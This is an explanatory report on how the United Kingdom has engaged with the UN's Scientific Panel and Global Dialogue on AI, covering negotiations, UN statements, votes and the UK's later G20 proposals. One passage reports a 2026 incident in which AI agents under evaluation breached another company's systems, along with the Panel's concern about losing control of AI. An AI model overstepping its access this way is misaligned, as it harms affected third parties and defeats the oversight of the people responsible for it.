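# The United Kingdom and the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI

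## What did the UN create in August 2025?

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-expert scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) and a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern the technology. The United Kingdom had already built a scientific assessment of its own, the International AI Safety Report, which covers the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the assessment was mandated by the nations at the summit the UK held at Bletchley Park in 2023.

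### From an advisory report to a resolution

The proposal for a UN panel came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 people from 33 countries that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up in October 2023. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members complained that most of the world had no part in existing efforts to govern AI. They checked which states had joined seven agreements and initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies), a statement by G7 ministers and the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley. Seven countries, including the UK, were party to all seven, while 118, most of them in the global South, were party to none.

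The advisory body's first recommendation was an independent scientific panel of 30 to 50 members, which would issue an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and ad hoc reports when new risks emerged. The panel was to build on work already under way, including the scientific report that the UK had commissioned. The second recommendation was a twice-yearly policy dialogue, where states could also share news of AI incidents that had overstretched their own agencies. The advisory body also proposed an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and computing capacity, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office inside the UN Secretariat. None of these five was part of what the General Assembly set up in August 2025.

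On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, stronger international governance of AI is one of the Compact's five objectives for digital cooperation. In the Compact, states committed to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the detailed terms to a further negotiation, which Costa Rica and Spain led through the first half of 2025.

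The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025, so no roll call records the UK's view of the text, or any other state's. The provisions below come from this four-page resolution unless another source is cited.

### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments or employers. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria, then recommends a list of 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration", but no government has a reserved seat. The list must balance regions and genders and include people from countries at different levels of technological development.

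The first call, the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, closed on 31 October 2025. The posts are unpaid. Candidates could come from AI research, applied fields such as health or agriculture, or related subjects such as law, ethics and the economic effects of AI. The United Nations says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026.

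No more than two members of the panel may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system cannot serve. The panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists two members each from China, Germany and the United States, and one from the UK, Sonia Livingstone.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so. The Assembly did not say what should happen once a member discloses a conflict, nor did it require disclosures to be public. These omissions matter in practice because four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Tony Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, previously negotiated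 on AI at the UN for the G77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries.

The Panel's main task is to write one report a year that synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members may also write thematic briefs on subjects they choose, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Assembly limited both the Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain.

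The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means that the Panel may inform policy but not recommend it. In the preliminary report of July 2026, for example, the members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, but they did not tell governments to restrict such systems. However, they also wrote in the summary that using AI safely in education and mental health "requires dedicated investments and policies", which a reader could fairly take as advice.

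Governments have limited input to the Panel. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear member states' views up to twice a year, but the United Nations explains that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments have a much larger role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known body of this type. Oweke writes that they help to frame the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers, and that a full assessment takes six to seven years. The AI panel has to report every year and does not need governments to approve its text.

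The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. On 3 March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Assembly set no rules of procedure, so, as Oweke points out, the co-chairs and vice-chairs must work out the rules themselves and then apply them. In the climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides how experts prepare and approve reports.

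The Panel's independence is disputed. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that states still influence the Panel because the Secretary-General draws up the shortlist, member states make the appointments, and the reports have to be ready for a political meeting whose date the Panel does not control. Some evidence supports the last point. The members first met in March 2026 and had to present something in Geneva in early July, which probably explains why they published only a preliminary report. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The other two points are weaker evidence of influence, since governments have no procedure for removing findings they dislike, and the members' terms are fixed.

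### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue takes place for up to two days each year, alongside an existing UN meeting, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The first was in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The second will be in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development.

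All UN member states can attend, together with companies, universities, civil society groups and technical organisations. Each meeting has a plenary for all participants with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. The Assembly listed seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries;
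- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The stated aim of these themes is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to close digital divides between and within countries. Safety, the subject of the UK's own assessment, is one of the seven themes. The organisers grouped the themes into four clusters for the Geneva meeting. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, safety shared a cluster with the compatibility of governance approaches, and capacity gaps shared one with open-source AI.

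The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. For 2026 the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

An ordinary session produces only that summary. Governments do not negotiate its wording, and it binds nobody. The United Nations says this is deliberate, because countries can take part on an equal footing when no text is under negotiation. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, concludes that a summary carries less political weight when nobody has negotiated it. Both are probably right, because a meeting of this kind gives small delegations less to fear and large ones less reason to change their policies.

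The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly did not specify what form the understandings should take. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* recounts that an earlier draft provided for a negotiated declaration, so the final wording is weaker. Still, the consultations are the only point in the process at which governments are supposed to agree on something, and a state that wants to shape the UN's position on AI, or to keep it modest, has good reason to take part.

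### Evidence, discussion and the absence of rules

The two bodies come together once a year, when the Scientific Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue and the participants discuss the evidence. Neither body can make rules, enforce standards or require a government to respond to a finding. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as "the space to act on" the Panel's science, but governments and companies would have to take any action afterwards, under their own laws or in other forums.

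The advisory body had compared the link between its proposed panel and dialogue to that between the IPCC and the UN climate conference. The comparison makes the AI arrangement seem stronger than it is, because governments at climate conferences negotiate decisions under a treaty and the Global Dialogue has no such treaty.

The arrangement is also provisional, because the Assembly may consider at the review of the Compact whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference. The Panel's first members serve until February 2029, so governments could reconsider its mandate before those members' terms end.

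### Who pays

The Assembly provided no new budget for either body. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates" by drawing on the whole UN system. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to that office and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, so the result looks like a compromise. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* says the office has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding, at a time when the UN is cutting its workforce.

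To fill the gap, the Assembly encouraged states, companies, foundations and financial institutions to contribute voluntarily, particularly to pay for travel by participants from developing countries. Contributions must be public. The Assembly set no criteria for acceptable donors and did not exclude AI companies, although governments broadly agreed that the Panel should be independent of the industry. For this reason, the Global Solutions Initiative called for clear and consistent vetting of outside money.

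The Panel's named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. Tech Policy Press found no amounts or conditions listed with the names. Spain also hosted a Panel meeting in Madrid in April 2026, described in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). The United Nations credits the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations (Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll) and Slovakia's foreign ministry with supporting travel to the first Global Dialogue. The UK is on neither list, though like every member state it pays into the UN's regular budget and so bears a share of whatever staff costs that budget covers.

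### Sequence of events

- **19 September 2024:** The advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- **22 September 2024:** The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact.
- **17 January to 17 July 2025:** Member states held consultations and worked through successive drafts, which the United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* lists by date.
- **26 August 2025:** The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325.
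- **25 September 2025:** The UN formally launched the Global Dialogue in New York and opened the call for Panel members.
- **4 February 2026:** Guterres proposed 40 names. The Assembly appointed them for a term that began on 12 February, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports.
- **3 March 2026:** The Panel held its inaugural meeting and elected its co-chairs.
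- **22 April 2026:** The Panel met in Madrid.
- **1 July 2026:** The Panel released its preliminary report.
- **6–7 July 2026:** Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.
- **16 October 2026:** The President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue.
- **3–4 May 2027:** The second Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York, where, the United Nations expects, the Panel's next annual report will inform the discussion.

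## What did the UK do while the two bodies were negotiated and appointed?

The UK joined the consensus on resolution 79/325 in August 2025 and almost certainly voted for the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026. Both times, its representatives asked for a panel that governments could not steer. In April 2023, by contrast, a previous British government had advised the UN against creating new structures for digital policy.

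### The UK's earlier record on AI

While the UN was collecting views on the planned Global Digital Compact, the UK government asked negotiators to avoid "creating new structures" or duplicating existing work, because the UN landscape was already crowded (*Contribution to the Global Digital Compact*, 2023). On AI, it wanted proportionate rules based on the risk of each use, with the OECD's principles as a possible reference point. It also wanted the Compact to leave lethal autonomous weapons to the UN expert group that already dealt with them.

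Two other parts of the submission fit the later UN bodies fairly well. The UK wanted the Compact to help develop an evidence base for policy. It also praised the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, because its founders had deliberately designed it without votes or formal decisions. Ordinary sessions of the Global Dialogue work in much the same way. In 2023, therefore, the UK objected to extra institutions but not to shared evidence or open discussion.

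Three months later the UK used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the expected briefers as Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) quotes James Kariuki, the UK's deputy ambassador, who hoped that "inclusive international cooperation" would promote safe and responsible use of AI.

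James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, gave a speech at the meeting that offers little support for PassBlue's headline. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that countries urgently needed to shape the global governance of AI, and that it should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. But he proposed no new UN body. He said the UK would build on existing initiatives, naming the OECD, the G20, the G7, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the ITU. He then announced that the UK would hold a summit on AI safety that autumn, which became the Bletchley meeting.

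The summit series soon moved away from the UK's priorities. France hosted the February 2025 meeting in Paris, a few weeks after the UN consultations on the Scientific Panel began, and broadened its focus to innovation and economic opportunity. According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the organisers pushed discussion of the International AI Safety Report into a back room, and presentations on security threats took place in hotels around the city.

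The UK and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. The UK said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. Many observers attributed the American refusal partly to the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion. The US vice-president, JD Vance, also used the summit to attack countries that wanted burdensome regulation. The two governments explained their positions differently, though either may have had other reasons it did not state.

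Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, doubts that the difference was real. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* argues that the UK turned away from AI safety in 2025 to match American priorities. Rachovitsa cites the refusal in Paris, the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, and a joint British and American proposal to rename the international network of such institutes, which the other members rejected. These are fair points, but the article also reports that the United States stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises while the UK took part in both and helped to lead them, which is evidence against full alignment.

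### What governments disputed

By 2025 the UK could no longer hope to avoid new structures, because the Global Digital Compact had provided for both bodies. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation over the bodies' terms, and Kenya negotiated for the G77 and China. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment in February, and by June Costa Rica and Spain had issued a first draft and two revisions. At that point, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned of "serious concerns" about whether the result would be transparent, effective and based on human rights. Denmark, speaking for the EU at the adoption, said the process had been tougher than expected.

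The hardest dispute was over the Scientific Panel's independence from governments. Oweke, who was on the developing countries' side in the negotiations, recalls that they wanted a light link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both positions were reasonable, because governments are more likely to use findings from a body that responds to their priorities and knows their circumstances, but the same access would let them put pressure on scientists whose conclusions they disliked.

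Iran's representative gave more detail of what the developing countries had sought, according to the automatic transcript of the adoption meeting (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2025). A letter from the G77 and China had asked for a plenary where governments would engage with the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Global Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for people from developing countries. The representative complained that the final text largely disregarded these requests. The northern countries had evidently won most of the argument over independence. The twice-yearly exchange between the Panel's co-chairs and member states is probably what remains of the proposed plenary.

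The dispute over the Global Dialogue ended closer to a compromise. The Group of 77 (2025) wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue", whereas the United States said that governments did not need to agree on common understandings and that trying to do so would discourage frank discussion. The facilitators dropped the negotiated declaration but kept consultations on common understandings for 2027.

Governments also differed over development. The top priority of the G77 and China was capacity building, by which they meant helping developing countries acquire the skills and means to use AI. The United States joined the consensus but dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a programme of "soft global governance".

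The EU said its two priorities from the start had been a dialogue open to all stakeholders, including companies and civil society, and the Panel's scientific independence. Iran wanted outside participants to remain in a supporting role. Russia insisted on a strict reading of the limit to non-military uses and said other UN forums should handle weapons. The UK had asked for a similar exclusion in 2023, at least for autonomous weapons.

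### The adoption and the UK's statement

The transcript of the adoption meeting on 26 August 2025 shows that the UK's representative spoke second, after Costa Rica, and gave an explanation of position, which is a statement of how a state interprets a text adopted without a vote. The United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, describes the speeches on AI by the G77 and China and by the EU but does not mention the UK's.

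The UK welcomed "a constructive outcome" and then focused mainly on who would sit on the Panel. Members had to act independently of governments and other interested parties, and the selection had to be open, transparent and based on merit. The UK supported a balance of regions, genders and disciplines, and said that perspectives from developing countries were vital to the Panel's legitimacy. But in its view credibility depended on "first ensuring scientific and technical excellence".

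The UK's most specific point was that the limit of two members per nationality existed solely to keep a geographic balance. It said the limit did not create "national entitlements or country slots" or give any delegation a role in designating members. The concern is understandable, because a large country could treat a maximum of two as a claim to two. At the same meeting, Iran took nearly the opposite view, saying that selection must remain "firmly under the authority of member states". Neither statement changed the resolution's rules on selection.

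The UK's one complaint was about cost. Before the adoption, a UN official had estimated part of the cost at $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that, excluding travel. The official could not yet estimate the cost of the meetings because their timing, location and format were undecided, and said that the Secretariat might ask for additional funds for 2026. The UK called the lack of clarity regrettable and said it would want to contain costs as governments settled the details. The estimated sums are small by the standards of the UN budget, so the complaint probably had more to do with the UK's general wish to make the organisation's finances sounder.

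Finally, the UK promised to "engage actively" in setting up the Panel and supported working groups that could bring in specialists. Such groups would let experts who were not among the Panel's forty members contribute, which would suit a country with many AI researchers and no guaranteed seat. The UK's statement did not mention the Global Dialogue, so it gives no basis for attributing a view on the Dialogue to the UK. The UK also did not comment on capacity building or the common understandings, the matters on which the United States and the G77 and China had the most to say.

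Joining the consensus is weaker evidence than the statement. The President of the Assembly asked whether members wished to adopt the draft, no one objected, and it passed. A state's silence shows only that it can accept the text or does not think opposing it is worthwhile. The EU joined although it was "not entirely satisfied". Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution but did not ask for a vote. The United States also allowed the text to pass, with reservations, and less than six months later it objected to the Panel being established at all.

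### September 2025

The following month David Lammy, by then deputy prime minister, spoke about AI at the Security Council and promoted two British initiatives, the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report. He had good reason to describe the UK's work on the security risks of advanced AI there, whatever the government thought of the Scientific Panel, because the Council deals with international peace and security and the Panel is not allowed to work on military matters. The speech therefore does not necessarily show that the UK preferred its own assessment to the new UN one.

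The UN launched the Global Dialogue in New York on 25 September. CADE's *UN launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that government and civil society representatives called for inclusive and adaptable rules, and that speakers paid particular attention to development in the global South. It does not name the governments that spoke, so it does not show whether the UK was among them.

### The vote of February 2026

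The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members. The Assembly appointed the 40 people by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

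The UK is not among those four, and it was very likely one of the 117 that voted in favour. Its representative was in the room and spoke after the vote, and Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that American allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour. Some doubt remains because 72 of the UN's 193 members neither voted nor abstained.

The United States objected both to the UN's role and to this particular panel. The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press also quotes Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Lovelace said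 that the selection of members was not transparent and that the United States would rather work with like-minded countries.

The first objection is hard to sustain because neither body can make rules. The complaint about selection has more merit. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Assembly then voted on the Secretary-General's list as a whole. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because the list included Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said that Russia had nominated Neznamov, who held a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a possible conflict of interest. The UK had raised a similar concern in August, when it insisted that members be independent of governments.

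The UK's representative said that trust in the Panel's independence, rigour and integrity was essential if people were to use its reports. He urged the members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The resolution had left these matters open. By asking the experts to settle them, the UK was again keeping governments out of the Panel's work, and publishing the procedures would let outsiders check that work. China used its time to ask the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

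The UK also spoke only for itself. Australia, Canada, Norway, Switzerland and the Republic of Korea had joined a statement by Cyprus on behalf of the EU that also called for scientific excellence and independence. The UK may have stayed out only because it wanted to make its point about procedures, and nothing in its remarks conflicts with the joint statement.

The UK voted the opposite way from the United States, a year after both had refused to sign in Paris. This is only weak evidence against the idea that British policy on AI simply follows American policy, because most other American allies voted the same way as the UK, and only two states voted against. The Assembly was also deciding only whether to appoint 40 people to a panel that already formally existed, and a yes vote did not commit the UK to any policy on AI or to any contribution beyond its normal UN dues.

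## What has the UK said since the panel began work?

In June 2026 the UK welcomed the Scientific Panel as a source of independent science and asked how its members would work. By autumn the government planned to seek an international agreement on AI through the G20, a forum of large economies that the UK will chair in 2027. When the Prime Minister's Office announced the details of this plan in November, it gave the UN bodies no role.

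### The briefing of 19 June

The Panel's co-chairs first briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out. Governments speaking only for themselves had three minutes each. The UN's automatic transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), records the UK's statement and the replies.

The UK's representative called the Panel "an important source of independent scientific insight" and said its main value was in strengthening the world's evidence on AI. This was warmer than the UK's statement of August 2025, which had mostly set out conditions for choosing the members. The UK wanted the evidence to inform international discussions, but it did not say where those discussions should take place or what they should produce. It again did not mention the Global Dialogue, which was less than three weeks away, though many other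 speakers did.

The UK encouraged the Panel to keep to "core scientific questions". Its examples were how people and organisations adopt AI, how it spreads, and how it enters critical sectors in a way that respects human rights. These subjects are broader than the risks of advanced AI, which the UK's own assessment already covers. The UK also asked the Panel to avoid duplicating that assessment.

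The UK, which had not discussed capacity building in August, now wanted it to improve access to scientific expertise, shared tools and methods of evaluating AI, "rather than infrastructure alone". Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for much more, including affordable financing, technology transfer and fair access to data. It asked what the Panel would recommend to give developing countries access to technology and infrastructure, and how they could overcome intellectual property barriers.

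Cost explains much of this difference. Teaching officials to test AI systems is cheap compared with building data centres, and the UK can share expertise from its AI Security Institute, which does this kind of testing. Technology transfer would also require companies to give up valuable knowledge. But the word "alone" left room for infrastructure, and some developing countries wanted the kind of help the UK described. Uganda's representative, who spoke next, said they lacked the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. The two kinds of help are hard to separate, since a government that knows how to test a model still needs computers to run the tests.

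### What the co-chairs answered

Most of the UK's questions were about how the Panel worked. In February it had asked the members to publish their procedures, and it now asked whether they would publish their methodology. It also asked how they shared the drafting with people outside the Panel, how they handled disagreements, how they would choose research questions over three years, and how they would work with other researchers without losing their independence. Finally, it asked how a panel that cannot prescribe policy would convey a clear need for governments to act.

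About an hour before the UK spoke, Bengio had answered a nearly identical question from the EU about findings that called for action. He said that if the Panel made recommendations, it would be "very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the evidence. Governments could apply their own values and preferences to that evidence in the Global Dialogue.

Ressa was less consistent, saying that recommending policies was the governments' job but telling them a moment later, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". This was probably a slip, since she was building on Bengio's answer. Still, several governments wanted recommendations. China hoped they would be "practical, effective, and actionable", and Brazil, Kenya and the Philippines also expected some. India had endorsed the statement by the G77 and China, but told the Panel to avoid prescribing policy. The UK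 assumed the same limit in its question.

Bengio's remarks on uncertainty came closest to answering the UK's question. He said that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies deploy the technology before the results are in. Governments therefore have to make some decisions before the evidence is complete, and the Panel can help by explaining how much is at stake. Under this approach, its members could describe a risk as severe and the evidence as incomplete, and leave the decision to governments.

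The co-chairs explained more fully how disagreements were handled. When drafting ended, each member could review the whole report and decide whether to sign off on it. Anyone who objected could not veto the majority's conclusions, but could have the disagreement stated at the end. No one did so for the preliminary report. After the UK spoke, Ressa added that members could challenge wording or register that they could not support it, and "that dissent stays visible".

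This is a sensible safeguard against one member blocking a report, but it reveals little about arguments members settle while drafting. Ressa had said earlier that seeking consensus pushed the text towards the centre, and described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The lack of formal dissents therefore does not mean that all 40 members found every conclusion equally convincing, or that none wanted a stronger warning.

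The UK also got a partial answer about the Panel's methods. Bengio had explained that seven working groups drafted the report, that all members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and that a smaller editorial group handled urgent decisions. Ressa said that the people who supported the Panel had "clear and limited roles". Neither said whether the Panel would publish its methodology or how it would set priorities for the full three years. Bengio had mentioned a possible mechanism for consulting outside experts but had given no details.

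Ressa gave the only reply that named the UK, a short one about the International AI Safety Report. Time was limited, and the President of the General Assembly had invited governments to submit questions in writing, so the UK may have received further answers later.

### The minister's answers in the Lords

Four days later, Baroness Lloyd answered questions on the global governance of AI in the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament. According to the Lords record of 23 June 2026, she said that the UK worked through the AI summit series, the G7, the UN, partnerships with other countries' AI security institutes, and bilateral programmes. She gave the UN no priority over the rest and did not mention the Scientific Panel. When a peer asked what leadership the UK could offer, she pointed to the AI Security Institute.

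Lloyd also avoided committing the government to binding rules. One peer asked when the UK would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed nearly two years before, and whether it should now champion binding international obligations. Lloyd gave no date. She said the convention suited the UK's policy of regulating AI sector by sector because it was flexible and created no new human rights obligations. Another peer suggested international regulations based on levels of risk, as with atomic energy. Lloyd preferred to keep cooperating with other countries and to remain "agile and nimble" as the technology developed.

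A bishop then asked about the coming meeting in Geneva. He wanted an assurance that the government was pressing for common standards on the origin and authenticity of digital content, so that people could recognise deepfakes. Lloyd did not give that assurance. She cited the Online Safety Act, a British law that applies whether or not AI produced the content, and said the UK would share its best practice through such dialogues, with the aim of having "standards globally that are based on the approach we are taking here".

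Her answer suggests the government saw the Global Dialogue as a chance to persuade other countries to adopt British methods. That is a reasonable but modest use of the meeting, since other governments can ignore the British example.

### The Geneva meeting

Nearly 4,000 people joined the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the opening speech by its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. Tammsaar said the objective was to understand differences better, find areas of convergence and collect best practices. Lloyd had described a similar objective in the Lords.

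Guterres told the meeting that his priorities were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. On safety, he called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. The UK had good reason to welcome this because it had asked for a focus on evaluation methods in June.

His proposals on capacity went well beyond what the UK had supported. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure was nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global fund to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. The UK's June statement was compatible with such a fund but did not commit the UK to paying into one.

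Song Haitao, a Panel member who directs an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that developing countries commonly lacked the capacity to assess AI technology, audit its safety and set standards. The UK's preferred kind of help could meet this need. Wang Lu and Chen Junxia (2026), in Xinhua's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, also report his view that China was building AI capacity in developing countries through the UN. If the UK wants to help these countries with evaluation, it will therefore have competition from China.

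On the day the meeting opened, Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, was due to urge countries to cooperate on AI safety and security before the technology fell into the wrong hands, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). The timing alone does not show that she was commenting on the Global Dialogue, and her emphasis on security was closer to Lammy's 2025 speech at the Security Council than to the UK's June statement on the Panel.

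Governments did not negotiate the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting, so the inclusion of a point the UK favours would not mean that other governments had accepted that point.

### September in New York

On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the UN's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's members concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

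Burnham addressed the General Assembly the next day. Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, called for the ambition "to renew the UN for our times". But Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that he planned to pursue global rules on AI through the G20. Stan adds that President Trump rejects such rules, though Burnham also announced a partnership with the United States on AI and defence. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reports Burnham's view that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI.

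On 23 September the Security Council held what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio was among the speakers. According to the paraphrase in Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang Xuqian and Tan Jingjing, 2026), the British foreign secretary, Miliband, said that governments had to ensure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent, and should prepare better for accidents. He added that countries could gain AI's full benefits only with regulation in place.

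In his reported remarks, Miliband did not say which forum should lead on regulation. Other governments were more explicit. Shang and Tan report that France's foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN, while Russia's representative wanted each state to decide how to keep AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

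A few days later, on 28 September 2026, Lord Wood gave the Foreign Office's written answer to a question from Lord Goldsmith about talks with other governments on regulating superintelligent AI. He named the AI Security Institute's work with its counterparts and an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, which the UK chairs. He did not mention the UN, but this is weak evidence of indifference to the new UN bodies, because he also left out the G20, which Burnham had just made central to his plans.

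### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the exchange. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the Institute said it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham said it was time to draw a line and insist that humans remain in control.

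He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four proposed guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks;
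- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK takes over the G20 presidency at the summit in Miami. Before then, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham told the MPs that the guardrails were the start of a conversation and that the UK did not have "a monopoly on the wisdom". He suggested that the independent experts might work inside AI companies.

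The Prime Minister's Office did not say whether the Compact would be binding or who would monitor compliance. The G20 cannot make law and normally works by consensus, so the most likely result is a political commitment, and even that would need support from governments with very different views. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK needs both the United States and China on board. Both belong to the G20, which helps, but moving the discussion there does not remove the American objection to global governance. Burnham seemed aware of this, since he told the MPs that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from Trump so that everyone would be "talking the same language".

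The announcement does not mention the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue or the UN. Burnham told the committee that his position came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and from the AI Security Institute, which is also drafting the standards. The Panel could have helped him, because its September brief covered the same danger of losing control. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member, had recommended adapting incident reporting and independent scrutiny from fields such as aviation and medicine. Burnham's second and third guardrails call for much the same things.

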